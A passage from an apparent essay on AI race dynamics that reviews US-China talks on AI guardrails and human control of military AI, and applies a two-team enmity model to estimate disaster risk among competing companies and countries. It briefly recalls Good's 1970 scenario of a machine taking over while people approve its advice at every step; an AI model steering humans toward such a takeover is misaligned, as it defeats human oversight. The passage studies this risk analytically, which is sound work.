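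The talks have since become a little more specific. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi spoke of making sure AI "remains under human control".

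None of these announcements limits how fast either country may develop its machines. A rule that humans must take part in decisions would not have stopped the takeover Good described in 1970 either, because people in that story approve the machine's advice at every step. The talks might still help by reducing enmity. In the two-team model with µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, a fall in enmity from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from about 17 per cent to zero. If enmity is nearer 1, the same fall of 0.1 leaves most of the risk.

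It is too early to tell which case applies. Relations between the two countries in 2026 combine friendly statements, an incident channel and a dispute over chips. They might look much the same whether the countries were going to agree on strict limits in, say, 2035 or never agree at all. A serious accident or a sudden lead for one side could change either government's mind.

### Which rivalry matters more

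Good blamed competition between countries, but much of the evidence from 2026 concerns companies. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of how other developers were behaving, and Amodei wrote of commercial incentives. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI were also both planning share sales that could break records, although OpenAI had postponed its own until at least the following year.

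Companies probably feel less enmity toward each other than countries do. A company that loses the race loses money, but its staff and owners still live in a working society if the winner's machine is safe. A country that loses might fear conquest. But more companies than countries may be racing. In the model with no knowledge of capabilities and µ at 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 33 per cent risk of disaster, and two countries with an enmity of 0.9 have a 44 per cent risk. With only two such companies, the risk would be zero.

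The size of the lead may also differ. Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its position by slowing down. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a US slowdown would slow China too, partly because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to exploit. If so, the main competitive threat to an American company is the other American company, and international competition alone leaves the United States time to be careful.

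Chip restrictions are meant to preserve that time, but they can also make China more hostile. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if restrictions double both.

A government that wants to end a race between its own companies can pass a law, but nobody can end a race between countries that way. Huamani and Chan report that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. International competition may therefore do its damage indirectly, by giving a government a reason to leave its companies unregulated. Good's argument in this form describes American policy in 2026 fairly well. But a government can change its policy, so the argument explains why a takeover would be hard to prevent without showing that it is unavoidable.
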